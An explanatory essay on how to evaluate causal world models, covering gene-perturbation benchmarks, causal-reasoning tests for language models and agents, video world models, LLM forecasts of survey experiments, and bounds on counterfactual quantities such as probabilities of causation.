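By the end of 2026, the evidence indicated that some models could predict some effects specific to an untested perturbation in some cell lines, and that training on other perturbations helped more than training on unperturbed cells. Deep networks had no consistent advantage over simpler methods across datasets and metrics, and every kind of model had trouble identifying which genes would respond. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models beat simple baselines. Miller and colleagues may be right that better metrics reveal an advantage, but benchmarks that reward predictions of perturbation-specific effects have so far shown small gains or mixed rankings.

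An evaluator can apply the lessons of this dispute to any world model:

- Hold out whole interventions. If a driving model has trained on emergency stops, testing it on other emergency stops shows little about how it would predict a maneuver it has never encountered. Report how different the held-out actions are from those in training.
- Score trivial baselines on the same test. These should include no change, the average response to all actions and, for combinations, the sum of the separate effects. For simulated data, add a baseline that exploits the simulator, such as sorting by variance. Report the model's gain over the best of them, with an interval.
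- Measure the noise with independent repeats. Two halves of one day's traffic share the same weather, just as two halves of a cell culture share clones, so repeat the action on another day. Include some actions that should do nothing, and check that the repeats don't agree about them.
- Choose a metric that rewards effects specific to the action. The average response should score poorly on it and an independent repeat should score well, provided the measurements are precise enough. The score should also fall if someone swaps the predictions for two different actions or multiplies them all by a thousand.

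## Testing language models and interactive world models

Language models are harder to test than the entries in the Virtual Cell Challenge, whose organizers could withhold their results from entrants because the results were unpublished. Language models train on much of the public internet, so the answer to a test question may be in their training data. A model that predicts that aspirin relieves headaches may be repeating a medical website, and its prediction would then be little evidence of how well it would do with an untested drug. Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots" in 2023.

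A model can predict well from a wrong or incomplete picture of the causes, even when the answer was not in its training data, as with models A and B of the headache diaries. Researchers have responded by testing models in invented worlds that appear in no training data, and by grading a model's account of the causes separately from its predictions.

### Questions with computed answers

In CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, a program generates a small causal model, computes the answer to a question about seeing, doing or imagining, and turns the model and question into a short story ending in a yes-or-no question. A question in this style might give the pharmacist's figures for mild headaches and migraines, explain that the type of headache affects both tablet-taking and recovery, and ask whether the tablet makes recovery more likely. Some of the stories contradict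 common sense or use made-up words, so remembered facts don't help. GPT-4 answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly, or 70 per cent with a prompt that led it through the steps of the calculation, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Corr2Cause, from an overlapping team in the same year, tests whether language models can infer causal relations from a list of correlations. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no hidden variable influences any of them. Then A must be a cause of C, because any other causal arrangement would make A and B correlate, barring an exact cancellation. The 17 language models the team tested did little better than chance. Models trained on such questions did very well, but not after the team renamed the variables or reworded the text.

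Newer models do better on Corr2Cause but are far from solving it. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found in 2025 that reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did considerably better than earlier models. Also in 2025, Sun and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. Its F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect set of answers, was 33 when they asked it directly and 48 when they had it build a causal diagram first.

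A perfect score on either set would show that a model reasons correctly from the causal information it is given. The stories in CLadder include the causal diagram and the probabilities. A pharmacist who asks about a real drug provides neither. If the model uses the wrong diagram, its answer will mislead her even if it calculates correctly. Both sets have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on the questions.

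### A laboratory with a hidden mechanism

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the model as an agent that chooses actions and sees their results in a simulated laboratory on "Planet X". The crystals there have a resonance frequency and properties such as temperature, radiation and conductivity. For each episode, a program draws a new SCM at random, with three to seven variables. The model gets no diagram and can't rely on remembered knowledge.

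The agent starts with a few records of earlier crystals. It can experiment on one crystal by changing a single property and reading all the others, up to 12 times in a world of four variables and 20 times in a world of six. It must then work out the frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same equations. It can see that crystal's other properties but cannot experiment on it.

Experiments in CausaLab differ slightly from do(X = x). Suppose a crystal's radiation is 5 and its temperature is a base value of 10 plus twice its radiation, which gives 20. With do(temperature = 50), the temperature would be 50 whatever the radiation. In CausaLab, an agent that requests 50 sets only the base value to 50, so the temperature becomes 50 + 10 = 60 and still depends on radiation. This still reveals the direction of causation, because it affects the variables that depend on temperature and leaves radiation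 unchanged.

At each step, the agent also writes down its current hypothesis in a fixed format: a list of arrows between variables, an equation for the frequency and the numbers in that equation. Yang and colleagues score the final frequency as right or wrong. They score the arrows by precision (the share of listed arrows that exist) and recall (the share of existing arrows that the agent listed). F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort in worlds with six variables.

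| Evidence | Correct frequency | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 experiments | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 records and 20 experiments | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With records alone, the agent nearly always predicted the frequency but listed less than a third of the arrows. Every arrow it listed was real, and it got the equation for the frequency entirely right. The missing arrows connected the other properties to each other. Leaving them out may even have been sensible, since it's often impossible to tell from records alone which way an arrow points. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, a web page about the benchmark, therefore goes too far in calling this result the right answer with the wrong mechanism.

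The missing arrows matter for predicting the effects of an action. Suppose radiation raises temperature, and each extra degree raises the frequency by 3 hertz. An agent that knows only the equation for the frequency can compute it for any crystal whose temperature it can observe, but it can't predict what turning up the radiation will do, because it doesn't know that the temperature will rise. The 92 per cent therefore measures only how well the agent predicts from observed values, and the agent needed experiments to learn what it must know to predict the effects of interventions.

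The agent recovered most of the diagram when it had both kinds of evidence. Its accuracy on the frequency was 12 points lower than with records alone, but chance could explain the gap because each figure comes from at most 50 worlds with one run each.

The results for experiments alone suggest that grading a written hypothesis can miss knowledge that the agent used. In worlds of four variables, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly after at most three experiments and no records, yet the arrows in its written hypothesis had an F1 of only 0.32. It could hardly have computed all those frequencies without the right equation, so it probably often failed to write down what it had worked out.

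In other results, agents found the right causes but not the size of their effects. When the equations contained squared terms, the accuracy of the smaller model GPT-5-mini in four-variable worlds fell from 48 to 24 per cent, although 90 per cent of the arrows it listed were still correct. GPT-5.2 did worse in larger worlds. It made no errors with three variables, but with seven it predicted 64 per cent of the frequencies correctly, and its diagrams contained an average of 4.8 errors in worlds with about 10 arrows.

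Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of experiments instead of letting it choose its own. In four-variable worlds, its accuracy rose from 48 to 90 per cent, while the F1 score for its arrows fell from 0.79 to 0.73. They conclude that an agent must choose its own experiments to recover the structure. But the drop in F1 is small for a sample of 50 worlds, and the rise in accuracy suggests that poorly chosen experiments caused most of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers.

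### Stopping too early

Agents typically left about half of their experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. According to the web page, the final hypothesis in successful runs agreed with 90.8 per cent of the data the agent had already collected, compared with only 45.6 per cent in failed runs. The agents that failed could have discovered that they were wrong by checking their hypothesis against the data they already had, without running another experiment.

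Requiring GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against its data before answering raised its accuracy in four-variable worlds from 48 to 60 per cent. That is six more correct answers out of 50, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Allowing more experiments helped only modestly.

The check can't detect a wrong hypothesis that fits all the data so far. In four-variable worlds, GPT-5.2 predicted 94 per cent of the frequencies, but its data were still compatible with an average of 3.6 causal structures. To choose among those, an agent has to look for an experiment for which they predict different results, just as the pharmacist could distinguish model A from model B by handing out tablets at random.

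Graph scores, like the scores for gene-perturbation models, also need to be compared with a trivial baseline. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, ran a similar test, in which the hidden diagram had to be recovered from records and a limited number of experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 31.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 had 22.9 per cent, while a diagram drawn at random scored 23.6 per cent. A classical causal discovery algorithm, using a simple rule for choosing experiments, reached 42.7 per cent. The language models tended to list too many arrows and the algorithm too few. Deb and colleagues present these figures as an audit of the benchmark, because its diagrams have so many arrows that random guessing scores well.

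We can estimate the same baseline for CausaLab, whose six-variable worlds have an average of 8.8 arrows out of 30 possible (each variable could point to any of the other five). A random diagram with the right number of arrows would have a precision and recall of about 8.8/30 = 0.29, and therefore the same F1. GPT-5.2's F1 of 0.80 is far above this baseline, but its F1 of 0.31 from experiments alone is close to it.

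### Testing what a model can do with its knowledge

Causal knowledge can take forms other than a written diagram, which many world models can't produce. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes *WorldTest*, a procedure in which an agent first explores a small world freely, with no score to maximize. The evaluator then changes the world or sets a goal in it, and scores only what the agent does. The agent might have to fill in a hidden part of the scene, notice when one of the rules changes, or reach a target arrangement.

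Warrier and colleagues built 43 grid worlds with three such tasks each and gave them to 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than every model on all three kinds of task. But the comparison favors people, because each model had one attempt at each problem, while the human score is the 80th percentile of the 20 people who attempted it. A pass-or-fail problem therefore counts as solved even if only five of the 20 solved it.

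People often reset the world to its starting state and then repeated many of the same actions, which let them change one thing and compare the results. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Resets and waiting made up 25 per cent of the distinct actions people took, but less than 7 per cent of those taken by any model. Waiting can be a useful experiment because it shows what happens without an intervention, like the untreated arm of a trial.

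*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) tests whether models can work out the exact consequences of an action in small programs, mostly games and animations, written in the block-based language Scratch. In one example, pressing the right arrow moves a basket, which catches an apple. The catch raises the score and changes a penguin's costume. Only six of the 496 recorded values change, so a model that predicts no change gets 98.8 per cent right. Lin therefore gives credit only when a model names a value that changes and correctly predicts its new value.

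Seven recent models had to predict one step ahead without seeing the program. The best, Opus-5, scored 30.0 per cent on simple invented programs, though that figure rests on 17 items. All seven scored zero on 72 items from projects that real users had written. Missing information partly explains these scores, because many programs with different rules would fit a single snapshot of a game. When the models could read the program, the best score on the 17 items rose to 55.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent from running the program. Since nothing was hidden, the remaining errors show that a model can read a complete program and still fail to work out what it will do.

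### Matched interventions on video models

Some world models generate video in response to a user's controls. In *WMEVAL*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) run the same sequence of actions in such a model and in the game engine Unity, whose simulated physics provides the reference. They compare the two on measures ranging from the speed of a ball to the direction of shadows. In one scene, a rolling ball should make a series of objects topple one after another. Google's Project Genie preserved the whole chain in 3 of 15 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 4 to 48 per cent. Across the six models they tested, Hu and colleagues found that videos could look convincing and follow the controls even when objects moved or collided wrongly.

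One generated video can look wrong for many reasons, so it helps to isolate the effect of a single change. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *MultiEcho*, simulate pairs of clips that match except for one physical quantity, such as how quickly heat spreads. They feed each clip to a video model and subtract one prediction from the other, which gives the model's predicted effect of the change. They then compare this with the difference between the two simulated futures:

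error ratio = size of (predicted effect − true effect) / size of true effect

The ratio is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a model that predicts that the change makes no difference. LeWM, one of the five models tested, predicted the effects of changes in heat, springs and bouncing balls no better than a model that ignored them, with ratios between 0.97 and 1.06 whatever the size of the change.

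Although LeWM failed with heat, its responses to changes in heat were regular. Zhu and Zhang could use three of its predictions to estimate the others with an error ratio of 0.556, even for the smallest changes. An evaluator who saw only that the model responded smoothly and consistently to interventions might have concluded that it had learned how heat spreads. LeWM had trained on a simulated robot arm, so its failure with heat is unsurprising. Zhu and Zhang also did not test the strongest current systems.

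The ratio can also exaggerate an error. For the smallest heat changes, the video generator Cosmos had a ratio of 5.8, but even a perfect copy of the true video would have scored 1.3 once its colors were rounded to the precision Cosmos uses. An evaluator should therefore work out the best achievable score before interpreting a bad one.

### Forecasting the results of real experiments

Testing a model on invented worlds prevents it from recalling the answers from memory, but most users want predictions about the real world. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. Such experiments typically show people different messages and ask for their opinions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as people of various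 backgrounds would after seeing each message, and used the difference between its average answers as the predicted effect.

The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. For studies that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, it was 0.90, so memory can't explain the result. Correcting for sampling noise raised the overall figure to 0.91. (That is a correlation, and its square, 0.83, is the share of the variation explained. The "91 per cent of the variation" quoted in the section on trials appears to confuse the two.)

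A forecaster can achieve a high correlation across many different experiments by knowing only the direction of each effect. If the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero, and the forecaster predicts +5 points for every positive effect and −5 for every negative one, its correlation with the true effects is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Knowing the direction is useful, but a campaign choosing among ten messages that all push people the same way needs to know which works best. Correlations were considerably lower in nine further "megastudies", which compare many treatments for the same outcome.

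Correlation also ignores the scale of the forecasts. GPT-4 generally predicted the direction of effects correctly but overestimated their size. Human forecasters exaggerate effects too, as DellaVigna and Vivalt found, but the problem is pronounced in language models. In 2025, Cui, Li and Zhou published a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in place of the participants. Depending on the model, 73 to 81 per cent of the original main effects reappeared, but they were usually much larger. When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one 68 to 83 per cent of the time. An organization that used such forecasts to decide which programs to try would rarely be able to identify those that have no effect.

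Forecasts for subgroups need a separate check. Hewitt and colleagues found broadly similar accuracy for women and men, for Black and White participants, and for Democrats and Republicans. But suppose one message moves Democrats by 10 points and Republicans by 4, another moves them by 2 and 8, and so on for many messages. A model that forecasts each message's average effect for both parties can correlate well with the results in each party without predicting any difference between them. Cui and colleagues found that 46 to 63 per cent of interaction effects (where one factor changes the effect of another) reappeared, a noticeably lower share than for main effects.

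Individual people's answers are even harder to predict. Also in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models each given one real person's answers to a long questionnaire. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers correlated with their human counterparts' answers at only about 0.2 on average.

The test on unpublished studies can't be repeated as is with newer models. Many of those studies are now public, as is the paper that analyzed them, so a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on both. A fair test of a new model needs experiments whose results come out after its training, and its forecasts must be recorded before those results appear. Even then, survey experiments are a favorable case, because language models are trained on an enormous number of written opinions. Success on them is weak evidence that a model can forecast the effects of a new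 drug or a change in a factory.

### Using forecasts without trusting them

Analysts can use a language model's forecasts to remove some of the chance differences between the arms of a trial, whether or not the forecasts are any good. Ruan and colleagues' method, CALM, does this with text that ordinary statistics can't easily use, such as what participants write about their moods.

Suppose a trial of a depression app assigns people by a fair coin. A language model reads what each person wrote before the trial and forecasts their score at the end. The analyst subtracts the part of the forecast that age, sex and other tabulated traits already predict. By chance, the remainder averages 4 points higher in the app's arm, which suggests that this arm got people who would have done better anyway. The analyst then compares the forecasts with real outcomes. If each forecast point goes with half a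 point of actual improvement, the weight is 0.5, and the estimated effect falls by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points.

This correction introduces no bias, because the coin makes the gap between the arms average zero over repeated trials, even if the forecasts are nonsense. In that case, the weight will also be close to zero, and the analyst loses almost nothing. Ruan and colleagues let the weight differ between treatments and kinds of people, since a model may interpret some people's writing more accurately than others'. In data from a real trial of depression apps, their method gave narrower confidence intervals than standard methods.

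The guarantee holds only if the forecasts don't depend on who received the treatment. This is harder to ensure when prompts include examples from the trial itself, because one participant's outcome then influences the forecasts for others. Ruan and colleagues address this by averaging forecasts over many small random sets of examples. Less obviously, forecasts could also depend on the treatment through the model's training data. In the trial of free access to scientific papers that Lowe and colleagues reanalyzed, the papers came out in 2007 and the outcome was their citations three years later. The training data of a language model built long afterwards might have shown which papers became well known. If free access contributed to that, the model's forecasts would depend on the treatment, and adjusting for them would remove part of the effect.

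None of this tests the model's causal predictions. To make the estimate more precise, the model only needs to predict which people will do well, and it can do that without predicting how the app affects them.

### Does competence imply a causal model?

Testing causal predictions one by one would be less necessary if every sufficiently capable system had to contain a correct causal model. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove a result of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). It concerns an agent that makes decisions under many changes to its surroundings, which are either interventions on individual variables or random mixtures of such interventions. The agent's regret is the best possible average payoff minus the average payoff it gets.

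They prove that if the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximate version, which becomes more accurate as the regret shrinks. As with the causal hierarchy theorem, any exceptions have measure zero.

A bet on the headache example shows how choices can reveal a causal model. A ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a customer's headache clears. An experimenter tells the agent that she will give the customer a tablet with probability q and will otherwise make sure the headache persists. Under model A, the headache clears with probability 0.8q, so the agent should buy if q is above 0.5. Under model B, the probability is 0.5q, so it should buy only if q is above 0.8. The experimenter can raise q until the agent starts to buy,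 then divide 0.4 by that q to get P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The proof uses such changes in the agent's decision to reconstruct the whole model.

The theorem rests on some demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well under every change in the set, and it knows which change has occurred. Good results on ordinary tests don't meet this condition. Agents based on models A and B would place equally good bets on customers who chose for themselves whether to take a tablet.
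- The agent's decision affects the payoff directly but doesn't affect the other variables that the payoff depends on. Buying a ticket doesn't change the headache, whereas braking changes the traffic behind. In a 2025 paper, Richens and other colleagues prove a related result for agents that do change their surroundings, if they can reliably achieve long sequences of goals.
- The best decision depends on the state of the world. An agent that should always buy the ticket needs no model at all.

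The theorem therefore can't replace interventional tests, because establishing that the agent is robust would itself require a great many of them. It is more useful in reverse, since it implies that an agent without a good causal model of what affects its payoff will do badly under some intervention. This gives evaluators a reason to keep looking for that intervention.

The theorem also does not explain how an agent could acquire the model. Richens and Everitt show what a robust agent must know, and the causal hierarchy theorem shows that passive records are generally not enough to learn it. Together, these results suggest that training on such records alone will not usually produce a robust agent unless its designers add the right assumptions.

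In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues give an example of accurate prediction without the expected mechanism. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law of gravity. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas the researchers found to describe them were physically meaningless and different for each sample of solar systems.

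This is consistent with the theorem, because nobody had shown that the network was robust to interventions. Planets follow nearly elliptical paths, and a network that has seen part of an ellipse can continue the curve without representing any force. Astronomers before Newton could predict planetary positions in much the same way.

The extra training only shows which patterns the network learns readily from a few examples, so the network could still contain information about forces in a form that this training failed to bring out, just as GPT-5.2 seems to have used equations that it didn't write down. A more direct test would push a simulated planet off course, give the network the size and direction of the push, and compare its predicted path with the simulator's. If the network only continues familiar curves, its predictions should be wrong immediately after the push, before it has received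 enough of the new orbit to continue that instead.

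## Counterfactual claims: what can be tested and what can only be bounded

Pushing a simulated planet off course tests a prediction about the effect of an action. We can't directly test whether a patient who recovered after a treatment would have recovered without it, because nobody can go back and withhold the treatment. A world model can still compute an answer, but two models that correctly predict the result of every possible trial can give opposite answers.

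### How a structural causal model computes an answer

An SCM answers a counterfactual question in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the noise from what actually happened.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the action with the alternative value.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the equations again with the same noise.

*Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the equations X₂ = 0.5X₁ + U₂ and X₃ = 0.7X₁ + 0.4X₂ + U₃. Suppose X₁ was 0.5, X₂ was 1 and X₃ was 1.5, and we want to know what X₃ would have been if X₂ had been 2. The equation for X₃ fits these values only if U₃ = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. With X₂ set to 2 and U₃ still at 0.75, X₃ = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

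The answer to a counterfactual question depends on the equations, and even a perfect trial may not reveal them. Suppose a very large trial finds that 60 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 40 per cent without it. Let N be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each patient. In both models, a patient recovers with treatment if N < 0.6. Without treatment, the patient recovers if N < 0.4 in the no-harm model and if N ≥ 0.6 in the mixed model.

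| | No-harm model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Recover only with treatment (helped) | 20% | 60% |
| Recover only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Recover either way | 40% | 0% |
| Recover neither way | 40% | 0% |
| Recovery rate with treatment | 60% | 60% |
| Recovery rate without treatment | 40% | 40% |

Now take a patient who received the treatment and recovered. In both models, abduction gives N < 0.6. Under the no-harm model, the patient would have recovered without treatment if N < 0.4, which has probability 0.4/0.6, or two in three. Under the mixed model, the patient would certainly have stayed ill. Enrolling more patients can't settle the matter, because each of them shows only one of the two outcomes. (The causal hierarchy theorem implies that such disagreements are typical.)

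Models' counterfactual predictions can differ just as much when outcomes are measured on a scale. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes an imaginary trial in which a patient's health score is the average for their dose plus noise. The average is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 below average. In one model, each patient's noise is the same at every dose, so Alice would have scored about 6.9 at a dose of 6. In another, the noise changes sign above a dose of 5, so she would have scored about 12.6. Both models predict the same spread of scores at every dose. Many statistical models add noise to an average with the unstated assumption that a patient who does badly at one dose would do equally badly, relative to the average, at any other.

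### How many people the treatment helps

The trial does rule out some answers. Let h be the share of patients who are helped, k the share who are harmed and a the share who recover either way. The trial gives h + a = 0.6 and k + a = 0.4, so h − k = 0.2. Since k can't be negative, h is at least 0.2. Everyone who is helped recovers with treatment, so h is at most 0.6. The treatment therefore helps between 20 and 60 per cent of patients and harms between 0 and 40 per cent.

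Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula:

max(0, P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)) ≤ P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0) ≤ min(P(Y₁ = 1), P(Y₀ = 0))

These bounds are sharp, which means that nobody can narrow them without more data or a further assumption. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that a single formula gives the sharp bounds for treatments and outcomes with any finite number of values.

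If we assume that the treatment harms no one, then k = 0 and h is exactly 0.2. People often make this assumption without noticing. For example, a doctor who sees a 20-point effect and tells patients that the treatment helps one in five of them has ruled out the mixed model, even though the trial data are consistent with it.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose half the patients are under 50. In this group, 90 per cent recover with treatment and 40 per cent without. Among older patients, 30 per cent recover with treatment and 40 per cent without, so the overall rates are still 60 and 40 per cent. The formula now implies that the treatment helps 50 to 60 per cent of younger patients and 0 to 30 per cent of older ones, or 25 to 45 per cent overall. The rates also imply that the treatment harms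 at least a tenth of older patients.

Observational data can help too, even when they are confounded. Suppose that outside the trial, patients from the same population choose for themselves:

| | Recovered | Stayed ill |
|---|---|---|
| Chose treatment | 45% | 5% |
| Declined treatment | 25% | 25% |

According to the trial, 40 per cent of the population would recover without treatment. Patients who declined treatment and recovered account for 25 of those 40 points, so the other 15 must be patients who chose treatment but would have recovered without it. Patients who chose treatment and recovered make up 45 per cent of the population, and at most 15 points of that 45 are patients who would have recovered anyway. The treatment therefore helps at least 30 per cent of the population.

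The upper limit on the share of patients helped depends on how many could be harmed. Harmed patients would stay ill with treatment and recover without it, so they must be among the 5 per cent who chose treatment and stayed ill or the 25 per cent who declined it and recovered. At most 30 per cent are therefore harmed, which means at most 50 per cent are helped.

| Evidence | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
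| Trial alone | 20–60% | 0–40% |
| Trial, assuming no one is harmed | 20% | 0% |
| Trial and patients' own choices | 30–50% | 10–30% |

The recovery rate among patients who chose for themselves contradicts the assumption that the treatment harms no one. Tian and Pearl's test is that, if the treatment harms no one, this rate must lie between the rates in the trial's two arms. Here it is 70 per cent, which is above both. An analyst who is certain on other grounds that the treatment harms no one should conclude instead that the trial and the records describe different populations.

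Tian and Pearl also use combined data to settle an imaginary lawsuit over Mr. A, who died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. A common formula divides the trial's excess deaths by all deaths on the drug, giving a 2/16, or 12.5 per cent, chance that the drug killed him. But patients who avoided the drug and died make up 28/2,000 = 1.4 per cent of the population, and the trial's death rate without the drug is also 1.4 per cent. So no one who chose the drug would have died without it, and it must have killed Mr. A.

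This conclusion is very sensitive to sampling error. If 15 untreated patients in the trial had died instead of 14, the probability that the drug killed Mr. A could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Counterfactual probabilities that experiments settle

Some counterfactual questions have a single answer. For example, how many of the patients who chose treatment would have recovered without it? These patients make up half the population, and we have just found that 15 per cent of the population chose treatment and would have recovered anyway, so the answer is 0.15/0.5 = 30 per cent. In general:

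P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1) = [P(Y₀ = 1) − P(X = 0, Y = 1)] / P(X = 1)

The trial supplies P(Y₀ = 1), and the records supply the other quantities. Of the patients who chose treatment, 90 per cent recovered, but only 30 per cent would have recovered without it, so treatment raised their recovery rate by 60 percentage points. By the same reasoning, treatment would have lowered the recovery rate of those who declined it by 20 points, from 50 per cent to 30 per cent.

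With three or more treatments, this subtraction isn't enough. It shows how many people who took drug A or drug B would have recovered without either, but not how many of those people took drug A.

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) settles the general case with two algorithms, ID\* and IDC\*. Both algorithms work like the ID algorithm described earlier, but they take a counterfactual query and use the results of every possible experiment instead of past records. IDC\* handles queries conditioned on what actually happened.

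Roughly, the algorithms fail when a query requires one variable to have two conflicting values and both values directly affect variables that share hidden causes. The simplest example is the proportion of patients helped by the treatment, which depends on the same patient's outcomes with and without it. The same noise affects both outcomes.

Shpitser and Pearl note that if every equation is linear, experiments settle every counterfactual. The evaluator then has to justify the linearity.

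### Recording a choice before randomizing

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) determine which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample directly, and they call these distributions realizable. Their work extends a procedure that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl introduced in 2015. Researchers used to think that they could sample only from observational and interventional distributions, and that they had to calculate any counterfactual probability from these.

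In a simple case, a hospital asks each patient whether they would choose the treatment, records the answer, and then assigns the treatment by a coin toss. With the same population as before, it would find these recovery rates:

| Patient's own choice | Assigned treatment | Assigned no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 90% | 30% |
| No treatment | 30% | 50% |

The top right cell is the counterfactual probability from the previous calculation, which the hospital now observes directly. The method also works with three or more treatments. It assumes that patients accurately report what they would have done, and that being asked doesn't affect their recovery. A car could avoid relying on drivers' reports by detecting the start of a pedal movement, then choosing at random between two safe levels of braking.

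Recording choices can also lead to better decisions. Suppose half of people would choose a treatment, but they recover 20 per cent of the time with it and 60 per cent without it. The other half would decline it, but they recover 60 per cent of the time with it and 20 per cent without it. An ordinary trial would find a 40 per cent recovery rate in both arms, so the treatment would look useless. Letting people choose gives a recovery rate of 20 per cent, while asking what they would choose and giving them the opposite gives 60 per cent. Raghavan and Bareinboim present other settings in which a strategy based on counterfactual data beats strategies based on observational or interventional data.

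Some experimenters can also send different versions of the same input to different parts of a system, as Park and Lee describe. In a hiring study, for example, researchers can change the name on a man's real résumé so that the employer believes he is a woman. His education and work history are still those of a man, so any difference in the employer's response is due to the name. Park and Lee require the analyst to list such capabilities, because a mathematically well-defined counterfactual can be impossible to produce in an experiment.

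None of this shows whether the treatment helped a particular patient. To find out, the hospital would need to see the same patient respond to the same illness twice, once with treatment and once without.

### Rerunning a case with the same noise

In a simulator, noise comes from a random number generator, so an engineer can save the random numbers, change the action and run the same case again. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) does this with two robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each query compares two actions under the same hidden friction, contacts and starting position. The evaluator picks alternative actions for each recorded run so that some change whether the robot succeeds and others don't. This prevents a model that always predicts "no difference" from scoring well.

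Engineers need to check that a rerun keeps the noise the same. If a program draws all its random numbers from one sequence and the new action uses one extra number, every later event gets a different number. Giving each source of noise its own sequence prevents this.

A good score in a simulator is evidence of how well a model handles that simulator's noise. On a real robot, nobody can directly observe the friction behind a particular slip, and two models can make the same predictions about everything visible while inferring different hidden conditions for the slip. Their predictions may then differ on whether a gentler grip would have prevented it.

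Language models also allow reruns. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) saves those numbers and reuses them with a different prompt. The method uses the Gumbel-max trick, in which the sampler adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then picked with exactly the probability the model assigned to it.

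Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.4 to an original prompt and 0.6 to a revised one, and otherwise answers "no". It answered "yes" to the original prompt. What would it have answered to the revised one?

| Method | Chance of "yes" to the revised prompt |
|---|---|
| Reuse the noise with the Gumbel-max trick | 100% |
| Reuse the noise with a sampler built like the mixed model | 0% |
| Run the model again with new noise | 60% |

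This example has the same probabilities as the trial and the same problem. With the Gumbel-max trick, another token can replace the chosen one only if its probability has risen relative to the chosen token's. This property, called counterfactual stability, plays the same role here as the assumption that the treatment harms no one.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends the last row of the table. If we regard the model's choice as truly random, its answer to one prompt carries no information about its answer to another, so we can just run it again on the new prompt. Beckers accepts that reusing noise helps with some tasks, such as comparing models with fewer runs. But reusing noise favors outputs close to the original, which is a drawback when looking for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different answer. An evaluator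 who has the real sampler and its random seed can rerun that exact program with the new prompt and see what it would have answered.

The noise can also be inferred later if nobody saved it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) samples noise values that could have produced an existing text, then reuses them to generate a new version from a modified model. In its experiments, common ways of editing models had considerable unwanted side effects. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing by changing the target score in the prompt and reusing the noise, so that the new essay resembles the original. The result is what the language model would have written, which may differ from what the student would have written.

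### Crossover trials and twins

In a crossover trial, each participant receives both treatments at different times, in random order. The pharmacist could give each customer aspirin for one headache and a placebo for another. To treat the two results as a customer's two potential outcomes, she must assume that the headaches are alike in every way that affects the outcome and that the first treatment has worn off before the second begins.

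Those assumptions matter. Suppose each headache clears with probability 0.5, whatever the customer takes. A quarter of customers will recover only with aspirin and another quarter only with the placebo, so aspirin will appear to help 25 per cent and harm 25 per cent even though it has no effect. Repeating the comparison over many headaches would show which customers tend to do better with aspirin, but not how any single headache would have turned out with the other treatment.

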